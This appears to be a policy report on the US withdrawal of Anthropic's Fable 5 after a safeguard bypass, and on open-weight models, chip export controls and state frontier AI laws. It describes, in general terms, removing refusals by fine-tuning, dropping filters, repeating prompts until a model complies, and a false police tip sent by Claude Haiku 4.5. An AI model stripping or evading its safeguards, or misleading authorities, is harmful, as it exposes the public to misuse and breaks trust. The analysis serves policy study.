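In a statement on 12 June, Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said that the weaknesses were minor, already known, and could be found by other public models without any bypass. The government had given it only verbal evidence. Before release, the company, the US and UK governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and nobody had found a universal bypass, one that would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic warned that if governments recalled models over flaws this small, developers would have to stop releasing models.

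Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and two models from OpenAI. Anthropic says it deliberately makes its filters block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. In its view, the Amazon researchers had reached only this safety margin.

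Anthropic has given outsiders more evidence to check about the danger. Its comparison names the models, so anyone with the same evidence could repeat it, though the company had an obvious interest in the result. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw, but the government has not published evidence that this flaw was serious.

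The government's account is better supported on what happened before the letter. Sacks and the officials who spoke to Politico said they had asked Anthropic to act voluntarily, and Anthropic did not deny this in its statements of 12 and 30 June. However, Sacks and the officials were all on the government's side of the dispute, and their accounts do not establish whether Anthropic saw enough evidence to judge the request.

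A fear of foreign spying may also have played a part. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this with it. Such a fear would at least explain why the order was about nationality. Concern about a bypass would not explain this, since a bypass is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one.

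Part of the disagreement would remain even if both sides accepted the same facts. Hoefer contrasts two ways a government can decide when to control a model. It can ask whether the model adds much to what an adversary could already do with other tools, or it can act whenever a model has a sensitive ability, whatever else is available. Anthropic's defence depends on the first approach. There is a serious argument for the second, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof of added danger may wait too long. But nearly every frontier model has some sensitive ability, so the second approach could justify restricting almost any of them. Hoefer expects officials to drift towards it anyway, because it requires much less knowledge of what other models can do.

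### What Anthropic changed and promised

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's cooperation had produced significant progress. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his letter exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter kept the restrictions on Fable 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, and to revise the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

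Anthropic's main technical change was a new filter for Fable 5, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When the filter blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 handles it instead. The new filter also blocks more harmless programming work. Because attackers are rare, even a small error rate can block many more harmless requests than malicious ones. If one request in 10,000 were malicious and a filter wrongly blocked 1% of the others, it would block about 100 harmless requests for each malicious one.

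The company also made broader promises:

- It will give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with staff to help test them.
- It will quickly tell the government about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share its fixes for independent testing.
- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government testing.
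- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, reports Lutnick's shorter account of the agreement. Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. According to Fortune (2026), he also said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. AI researchers apply that term to a model's goals, but Lutnick did not explain what he meant by it.

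Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of bypasses. The draft scale rates how much a bypass lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first measure. A shared scale might have helped in June by giving the two sides something more specific to argue about than whether the model was safe.

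### Critics, Congress and the courts

People with different views on AI regulation criticized the order. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who generally oppose heavy regulation of AI and had disagreed with Anthropic's support for it. They called the order "horrible for the broader AI ecosystem" because companies that feared unexplained orders would delay new models. AI Village, a group of security researchers, accepts that countries may regulate their companies, but it says in *On Fable and Export Controls* that it helped draft an open letter asking the government to reconsider and to adopt a more transparent process.

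Anthropic also supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, which Amodei had proposed days before the letter arrived. The company objected that this order lacked a transparent process based on technical facts. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it.

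Some critics suspected that the order was revenge. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. In mid-June, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Later that month, however, DW reported that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This weakens the suspicion but does not remove it, because the request to OpenAI was much milder than the order to Anthropic, which was backed by criminal penalties.

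Two courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation, though neither ruling was about the export order. In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, struck down the designation as a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In September a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in a separate case, as Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reported, and Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider.

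On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that had built its platform on Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the export order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. The government lifted the controls a week later, so Legion no longer needed an urgent injunction. The suit has produced no reported ruling on whether the order was lawful.

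On 18 June two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick 12 questions, including what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same ability, and who could restore access and by what criteria. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered some of these questions at a House hearing covered by S&P Global (2026). He said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. He confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to.

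### Speed, precision and legitimacy

The withdrawal is direct evidence against the claim that governments cannot reverse a deployment. Both models were offline three days after release, and one day after the White House heard about the bypass. By comparison, OpenAI took five days to undo its flattering update to GPT-4o, even though it was eager to do so. Khodjaev's pessimism rests partly on how slowly legislatures act, but here officials used a power from a 2018 law instead of waiting for a new one.

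Some of that speed depended on favourable conditions. Anthropic is an American company, it hosts its models, and it obeyed an order it considered wrong. If it had published the weights, the government could not have recalled the copies. A foreign developer might have ignored the order. The government also learned of the bypass from another company, which may hesitate to report the next one now that a report has led to the withdrawal of a business partner's product.

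In the formula for corrective capacity, e and r were both close to 1 for stopping further use of the models. But the formula assumes a harmful deployment, and Anthropic and the government disagree about whether this one was harmful. If Anthropic is right, the government showed that it could shut down a model quickly, but not that it could judge when a shutdown was warranted.

The order was much less precise, since it was aimed at foreign nationals but removed the models from everyone. Anthropic said Fable 5 reached hundreds of millions of people. Those who lost access included Glasswing partners who were using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses before attackers did, and American businesses such as Legion. Axios reported that allied countries' cyber defences suffered too. The lockout lasted 14 days for the first approved users of Mythos 5 and 19 days for users of Fable 5. Many customers could fall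 back on older Claude models, which limited the damage, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of the total.

If Anthropic's comparison is right, attackers could get the same help from other models, so the order did little to remove the ability that worried officials. The order would also have let American criminals keep using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality. A better-aimed measure would have restricted the dangerous behaviour for everyone, as the new filter eventually did. That filter took time to build, but in the meantime Anthropic might have blocked all security-related work and left the rest of the model running. Officials had just seen one safeguard fail, though, so they had some reason to doubt that a cruder one would work.

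The case is weakest on legitimacy. Hoefer points out that CAISI already tests frontier models but that there is no published standard for which results should lead to which restrictions. The government did not publish its evidence, and the letter offered no hearing. Anthropic could apply for licences, but a procedure designed for individual shipments is of little use to a service with customers all over the world. In practice, the company had to negotiate with the officials who had imposed the restriction, without published criteria for lifting it.

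Some secrecy and haste were reasonable, because details of a working bypass would help attackers, who could use it while a month of hearings went on. But officials could have acted first and explained themselves soon afterwards, and the House members offered to hear classified evidence in private. The result fits Rost's comparison of six other arrangements, which found that legitimacy was under strain more often than the power to halt a system was.

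The lack of a standard may also affect companies that never receive a letter. At the July hearing Kessler said developers now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He was referring to developers that do not follow a June executive order, which sets up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to new models. The threat will probably make more developers take part. But a developer that does not know which test results would prompt a letter can't design its safeguards to avoid one, and may decide that staying on good terms with officials would protect it better than working on safeguards.

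## Open-weight models and controls on AI chips

The government could take Fable 5 offline in June because Anthropic had kept the weights on servers it controlled. Nobody can do that to an open-weight model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. Anyone could download them from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and the licence let people modify R1 and sell products built on it. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* uses R1 as its example of a model that is permanently "beyond anyone's power to withdraw".

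### Why nobody can recall R1

If a government somehow deleted 99% of 10,000 copies of DeepSeek's R1 model, the owners of the other 100 could replace the lost ones within days. A recall of faulty cars does not have this problem, because the cars left on the road cannot be copied. DeepSeek could not help much, since downloaded copies run without any connection to the company, which does not know who has them and cannot switch them off.

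Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. A developer teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests by training it on examples of refusal, which adjusts the weights. Further training on examples of compliance makes the refusals fade, and it takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used in the original training. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions about topics that China censors, and published the result. The same method can remove a refusal to write attack code. Filters are even easier to remove, because they are separate programs that a developer runs alongside a hosted model, and someone running a private copy can leave them out.

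According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, strengthen safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who has access and withdraw the model.

Some recent open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit. When DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers just repeated the request a few times. CAISI, the US government's testing body, found that GLM-5.2 would help to develop attacks but might resist manipulation by outsiders better than other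 Chinese open-weight models. That resistance is useful to a hospital that connects the model to its email, but it does not hinder an attacker who has the weights.

Authorities can still restrict some of the services that distribute or run a released model. Hugging Face can delete a download page, and a cloud provider can refuse to run the model for its customers, which would stop some people who lack the skill or hardware to run it themselves. Regulators can also act against a developer's own hosted service. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app ten days after R1's release because of how the company handled personal data, but the block did not affect copies of the weights on Italian computers.

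The developer can also hold back its next model. In August 2026 Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. During the delay, Z.ai could still have changed the model or cancelled the release. Faults in an open-weight model are much harder to correct after its release.

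### The case for publishing weights

Users benefit from the same permanence that worries regulators. AISI points out that an open-weight model gives people a dependable base that no provider can change or retire. The users who protested against the loss of GPT-4o could have kept using it if they'd had the weights. A hospital can also run an open-weight model on its own computers, so that patient records stay within the hospital.

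Outside scrutiny is also easier, since anyone can examine R1's inner workings without asking DeepSeek. AISI says some safety research, including some of its own, needs this access. But weights do not reveal everything an auditor would want to see. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

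Open weights also increase competition, since many companies can host the same model and undercut one another. In a September comparison by Mozilla, the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a widely used index, at 60% of the price. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has long campaigned for open software. Its report describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on their phones without a signal, and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. These are good arguments for open models in general, but they apply less to frontier models, because a government could restrict the release of the most capable weights without restricting a cassava app.

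The argument from defence is more evenly balanced. AISI had models attack a simulated company network, a task it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full-length run cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices a hospital's security staff could afford to test their own network regularly, but criminals could also afford to attack it, and whichever side acted faster would gain more. *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, summarises an October report in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. Shipping updates sooner would give attackers less time to exploit published fixes, whether or not their model was open.

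According to Mozilla, officials in Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban could have stopped American companies from publishing or hosting these models, but it would not have bound DeepSeek or Z.ai, or erased the copies that people already had.

### How long a withdrawal keeps an ability scarce

Open-weight models also limit what a government can achieve by withdrawing a hosted model. If an open-weight model soon offers the same dangerous ability, the withdrawal no longer protects the public from that ability, but customers still go without the hosted model.

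Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones, using an index that combines many tests. He measured the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Claude Fable 5.1 had matched its score 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release.

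Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI put the average overall lag since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on hacking.

| Estimate | Overall lag | Lag in hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | 3 months | |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months | |
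| Barry, October 2026 | | 6–7 months |
| AISI, on models released by June 2026 | | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 in June 2026 | 6 months | 4 months |

CAISI based its figures on the release dates of the closed models it considered similar to GLM-5.2, which were December 2025 for overall ability and February 2026 for hacking. It therefore found a smaller lag in hacking than in overall ability, while Raschka's and Barry's results suggest the opposite, so open models may not always be further behind in hacking. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4–6 months on public ones but 8–10 months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. Three months may therefore be an underestimate.

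Suppose a government withdraws a hosted model for a year on the day of its release, and an open equivalent arrives three months later. The withdrawal keeps the ability scarce for three months. For the other nine, it mainly inconveniences the model's customers. More generally,

months of scarcity = the smaller of T and L − s

where T is the length of the withdrawal, L is the lag and s is how long the hosted model had been available before the withdrawal. (If s is larger than L, the answer is zero.) With a lag of six and a half months, a year-long withdrawal on release day would keep the ability scarce for a little over half the year. If the model had already been on sale for two months and the lag was three, only one month of scarcity would remain.

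This calculation makes several assumptions:

- Somebody publishes the weights of an equivalent model, instead of deciding that it is too dangerous.
- The lag on the index is also the lag in the ability that worries the government.
- No other hosted model offers the ability sooner.
- Attackers have the hardware and skill to run the open model, or can pay someone to run it for them.
- Withdrawing the hosted model does not slow down the developers of open ones.

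The withdrawal of Fable 5 lasted 19 days, much shorter than any of these lags. A rough check using Raschka's data suggests that, if it had lasted a year, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have overtaken Fable 5's overall score on 4 November, less than five months in. Based on Barry's lag, an open model would have matched Fable 5 at hacking between early December and early January. These dates don't show that an attacker could do everything with the open model that officials feared from Fable 5, but they suggest that a year-long order would have achieved little for more than five of its twelve months.

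In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models were catching up too quickly for limits on hosted ones to matter. Some of the excitement behind that view was premature. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported praise for GLM-5.2 for matching models like Claude Opus 4.8 at working unattended, but AISI found its hacking ability closer to that of the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare, and a few months can be very useful to a hospital that is repairing its software. The June order wasted some of that time by also cutting off the partners who were using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses.

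### Chips as a chokepoint

A government that cannot recall open weights might still influence who can train the next model by controlling advanced chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of these chips, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan using machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can supply. The chips also need a special kind of fast memory, which comes mainly from three companies, including Samsung. Koonin thinks AI has no physical chokepoint and that for a determined developer "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice". That may be true of small models, but frontier models depend on this supply chain, which Just Security calls a chokepoint that governments can "actually grip". It expects controls to gain time rather than last forever.

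The United States has restricted exports of these chips to China since October 2022, but for most of that time the rules did not cover renting them. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had concluded in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in a Malaysian data centre. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, stressed that sending such chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary required a licence, but this did not stop a Malaysian company from buying chips and renting them out.

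A new rule largely closed the gap on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need one, although qualifying American companies there are exempt. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

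Because the rule regulates the chips, BIS does not have to argue that using a computer remotely is an export. Its order against Fable 5 depended on a similar argument about using a model.

The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model on which it built R1, with 2,048 chips of about the same rating in just under two months. With 760 it would have needed about five months. The limit would therefore have slowed, but not prevented, the training of a leading open model of early 2025. It is much more restrictive for a company training one of the far larger models of 2026. Splitting the work among several sites would not necessarily avoid the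 limit, because the rule adds together the computing power of linked data centres that share resources.

### Smuggling and changes of policy

Koonin can point out that countries have often evaded export controls, including those on chips, by routing goods through third countries or developing their own substitutes. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive told senators on 3 December, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips". Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, in June 2025 after inspections of Megaspeed's data centres. Huang said Nvidia's staff had the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look inside some of the boxes. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) adds that Nvidia has found no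 proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, and that the Justice Department is also investigating.

Huang's testimony shows that some chips get past the controls, but not how many. A few hundred smuggled chips could run many copies of an existing model. To train a new frontier model, a company would need to smuggle many thousands, install them together and keep them supplied with power and spare parts. Investigators could look for signs of each step. Nvidia has also developed software to help locate its chips. Chips are therefore more like the equipment that nuclear inspectors track than Koonin acknowledges, although a chip is much easier to hide than an enrichment plant.

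Policy can weaken the controls as much as smuggling does. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China. Ten months later the government tightened the rules on renting chips. The controls are still a chokepoint, but their effect depends on political will, so this limit is contingent rather than structural.

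The best evidence that access to chips matters comes from the companies that may lose it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, which usually leaves about six months between major releases, expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Z.ai had planned to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters in November, but the new rule could delay it until 2027. These accounts are predictions from unnamed people familiar with the companies, so they cannot settle how well the rule will work, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a credit card is enough to get access to chips.

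A longer gap between releases would also change the earlier calculation about withdrawals. Suppose Moonshot were the only developer of leading open models, and each new model were two months behind the closed frontier on release. With six months between releases, the lag would grow from two months to eight, averaging five; with twelve months between releases, it would grow to fourteen, averaging eight. Other companies' releases would shorten the lag in practice, while a chip shortage could make each new model start further behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a figure of up to nine months for the possible lag of Chinese models. Chip controls could therefore make withdrawing a hosted model more useful, even though they don't affect the hosted model itself.

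More efficient designs weaken controls on AI chips. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times that size. If that is right, developers can now get more capability from the same number of chips.

### What chip controls cannot reach

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. If each of GLM-5.4's 750 billion parameters takes up one byte, its weights fill 750 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so ten could store the weights and leave a little memory for running the model. Ten chips are just over 1% of the new rule's threshold. A criminal group could rent that many for an afternoon, buy older ones or use a smaller model. Restrictions on new chips also won't stop the chips people already own from working.

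Chip controls can therefore affect who trains large models and how many customers a foreign company can serve at once. But they cannot stop people from using R1, GLM-5.3 or any other model whose weights are already public, so r stays close to zero for the harms those models make possible.

The United States also no longer has a specific export control on model weights. Officials created one in January 2025, announced in May 2025 that they would not enforce it, and formally removed it in the November rule. It had exempted published weights anyway.

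### Distillation

A company with too few chips can avoid some of the work through distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. The stronger model's developer has already done the long trial and error that made those answers good. DeepSeek used this method openly when it released R1. It made six smaller models by training open models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples it had prepared using R1.

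Distillation, in which a company trains its model on a stronger model's answers, can weaken chip controls because the stronger model's developer has already done part of the computing. The company still needs a capable model to start from and enough chips to train it further. Distillation also makes it easier to catch up than to take the lead, since the answers come from a model that already exists.

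Developers of hosted models can make it harder for others to train on their models' answers, because the questions pass through their servers. They can look for accounts that send unusual numbers of similar requests, close them, and hide the detailed reasoning that would be most useful for training. The Business Times reports that such efforts by OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed Chinese developers, and one of its sources said that increasingly effective safeguards contributed to Z.ai's delay. A careful company can spread its questions over many accounts to avoid detection, so the two sides have to keep adapting to each other, much as they do with misuse.

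Withdrawing a hosted model would stop others from distilling it, except from answers they had already collected. This is why the calculation for Fable 5 needed the assumption that withdrawal does not slow open developers. If those developers relied heavily on Fable 5's answers, a year-long withdrawal might keep the ability scarce for longer than the usual lag suggests. Withdrawing an open-weight model would not stop distillation, because anyone can run a private copy and collect as many answers as their chips can produce.

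## State frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Congress has passed no general safety law for frontier AI developers, so three states have written their own. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. All three laws require developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents to the state. New York and Illinois copied many of California's definitions word for word, but the laws differ on deadlines, audits and penalties.

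| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in January 2027, safety frameworks and audits in January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
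| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Power to stop a dangerous release | None | None | None |

### Which developers the laws cover

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has further duties. The amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) and the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) use the same two thresholds.

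The computing threshold leaves out some capable models. Even at full theoretical speed, the chips that trained DeepSeek's V3 could have performed only about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in the time the company used them, a fifth of the threshold. Larger open-weight models can exceed it, but while the laws require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, they do not stop a developer from publishing weights. A state would also struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese company with no American assets.

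The penalties in New York and Illinois also apply only to large frontier developers, those above the revenue threshold. A well-funded start-up with no product yet could train a frontier model and would have to report serious incidents, but the attorney general could not fine it under these laws for failing to report them.

### What developers must publish

Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework explains how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside testers, and how it responds to incidents. With each new frontier model, the company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

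The framework must cover models the company uses internally, and the company must send the state summaries of the risks from that use, normally every three months. This requirement is useful because all the incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened during tests or internal work.

None of the laws sets a safety standard that a model must meet. Each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and California requires it only to describe how it "approaches" each subject. New York requires a description "in detail" of how the company "handles" them, which leaves less room for vagueness. A company can also change its framework, and so withdraw a promise to delay a risky release, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

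Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the public can evaluate and the state can enforce. Enforcement is an improvement on promises without penalties, but it also gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to remove any promise that might be expensive to keep. Having to justify the change in public should discourage the most obvious retreats, but it would do little about promises that were vague from the start.

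The laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They must generally explain the redactions and must keep the original text for five years.

### Which incidents developers must report

The reporting duty is narrow because all three laws define catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

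A developer must report harm that results from such a risk, as well as a loss of control, or unauthorised access to the model's weights, that leads to death or injury. It must also report deception by the model if the deception undermines the developer's controls, shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

In the hypothetical hospital case, the developer might have nothing to report, because the break-ins would have to injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Even then, the developer could argue that the criminals were supervising the model. Anthropic's 2026 incidents probably also fall outside the definition, since in its published accounts the company mentions no deaths or injuries and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

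According to an official California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed the range of reportable incidents as the bill moved through the legislature and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois matches New York's 72-hour deadline, which runs from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In all three states, an imminent risk of death or serious injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours.

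The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police was far too minor for these laws to cover, but it shows how much the difference between their deadlines could matter. Anthropic told the police nine days after it found the tip, which would have met California's deadline and missed the other two. None of the deadlines would have started during the 72 days before anyone noticed the tip. The deadlines can get information to officials sooner once a developer has found a fault, but they don't make the developer look for one.

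### The Illinois audits

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, which it chooses and pays itself. The auditor must have relevant expertise, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

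Auditors will have a legal right to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. At present, evaluators usually have to negotiate for this access. The company can require them to read sensitive documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes.

The audit checks whether the developer met its legal duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass. The auditor must describe any material departures from the requirements and assess the developer's internal controls.

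Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can request the report, but the law guarantees them only a redacted version. Brundage and colleagues would give regulators the full text in some cases. If an audit reveals a serious breach, the attorney general still has to decide whether to sue.

California has so far encouraged audits without requiring them. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes one law that creates a voluntary scheme for government-approved auditors and another that requires AI auditors to join a public register from 2029. A company that volunteers for an audit under the first law can use the audit as evidence if someone later sues over harm from its AI, though it would not decide the case.

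### When a fine deters

Consider a company that weighs only money. A fine gives it a reason to obey a rule if

p × F > G

where F is the fine, p is the chance that the company will have to pay it, and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule. Since p combines the chances that someone discovers the breach, that the attorney general sues and that the state wins, it can be small even for a serious violation.

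According to the law firm ZwillGen (2025), SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

Suppose a developer has promised in its framework to test a new safeguard for a month before each release, but would earn an extra $100 million by skipping the test. A single $1 million fine would not outweigh that gain, because even a developer certain to be fined would come out $99 million ahead. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the original act would have allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but a single fine of either size would also have been too small. A 2025 column in the New York Law Journal called the stakes under the final law "modest".

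The fines look more adequate for duties that cost little to meet. Publishing a framework or filing an incident report may take a few weeks of staff time, so a company gains little by refusing. If skipping a document saved $200,000, a $1 million fine would deter the company as long as p, the chance of being fined, was above 0.2. The gain from skipping it could be much larger if the document contained something embarrassing. The laws are therefore much better suited to making companies publish and report than to making them give up a profitable release.

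### Costs beyond a single fine

The maximum penalty applies to each violation, so penalties can add up. If the attorney general won the maximum every time, 35 violations would cost a company $103 million in New York or Illinois. In California, it would take 101 violations to exceed $100 million.

The New York and Illinois laws do not specify whether a company that ignores its framework for 60 days has committed one violation or 60, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $178 million, depending on how courts count. A $178 million penalty would outweigh the gain in the example if p were above about 0.56. A court might reject the daily count or set penalties well below the maximum, since the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

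A public lawsuit could also drive customers away. If R is the resulting financial loss, the condition becomes p × (F + R) > G. With an even chance of getting caught and a fine of $1 million, R would have to exceed $199 million to outweigh a gain of $100 million. That is about a day and a half of sales for the company with $50 billion in revenue. A loss of this size is plausible, because a hospital chain or government department might well leave a supplier that had lied about safety. But the loss also depends on whether customers hear about the case and have a good alternative.

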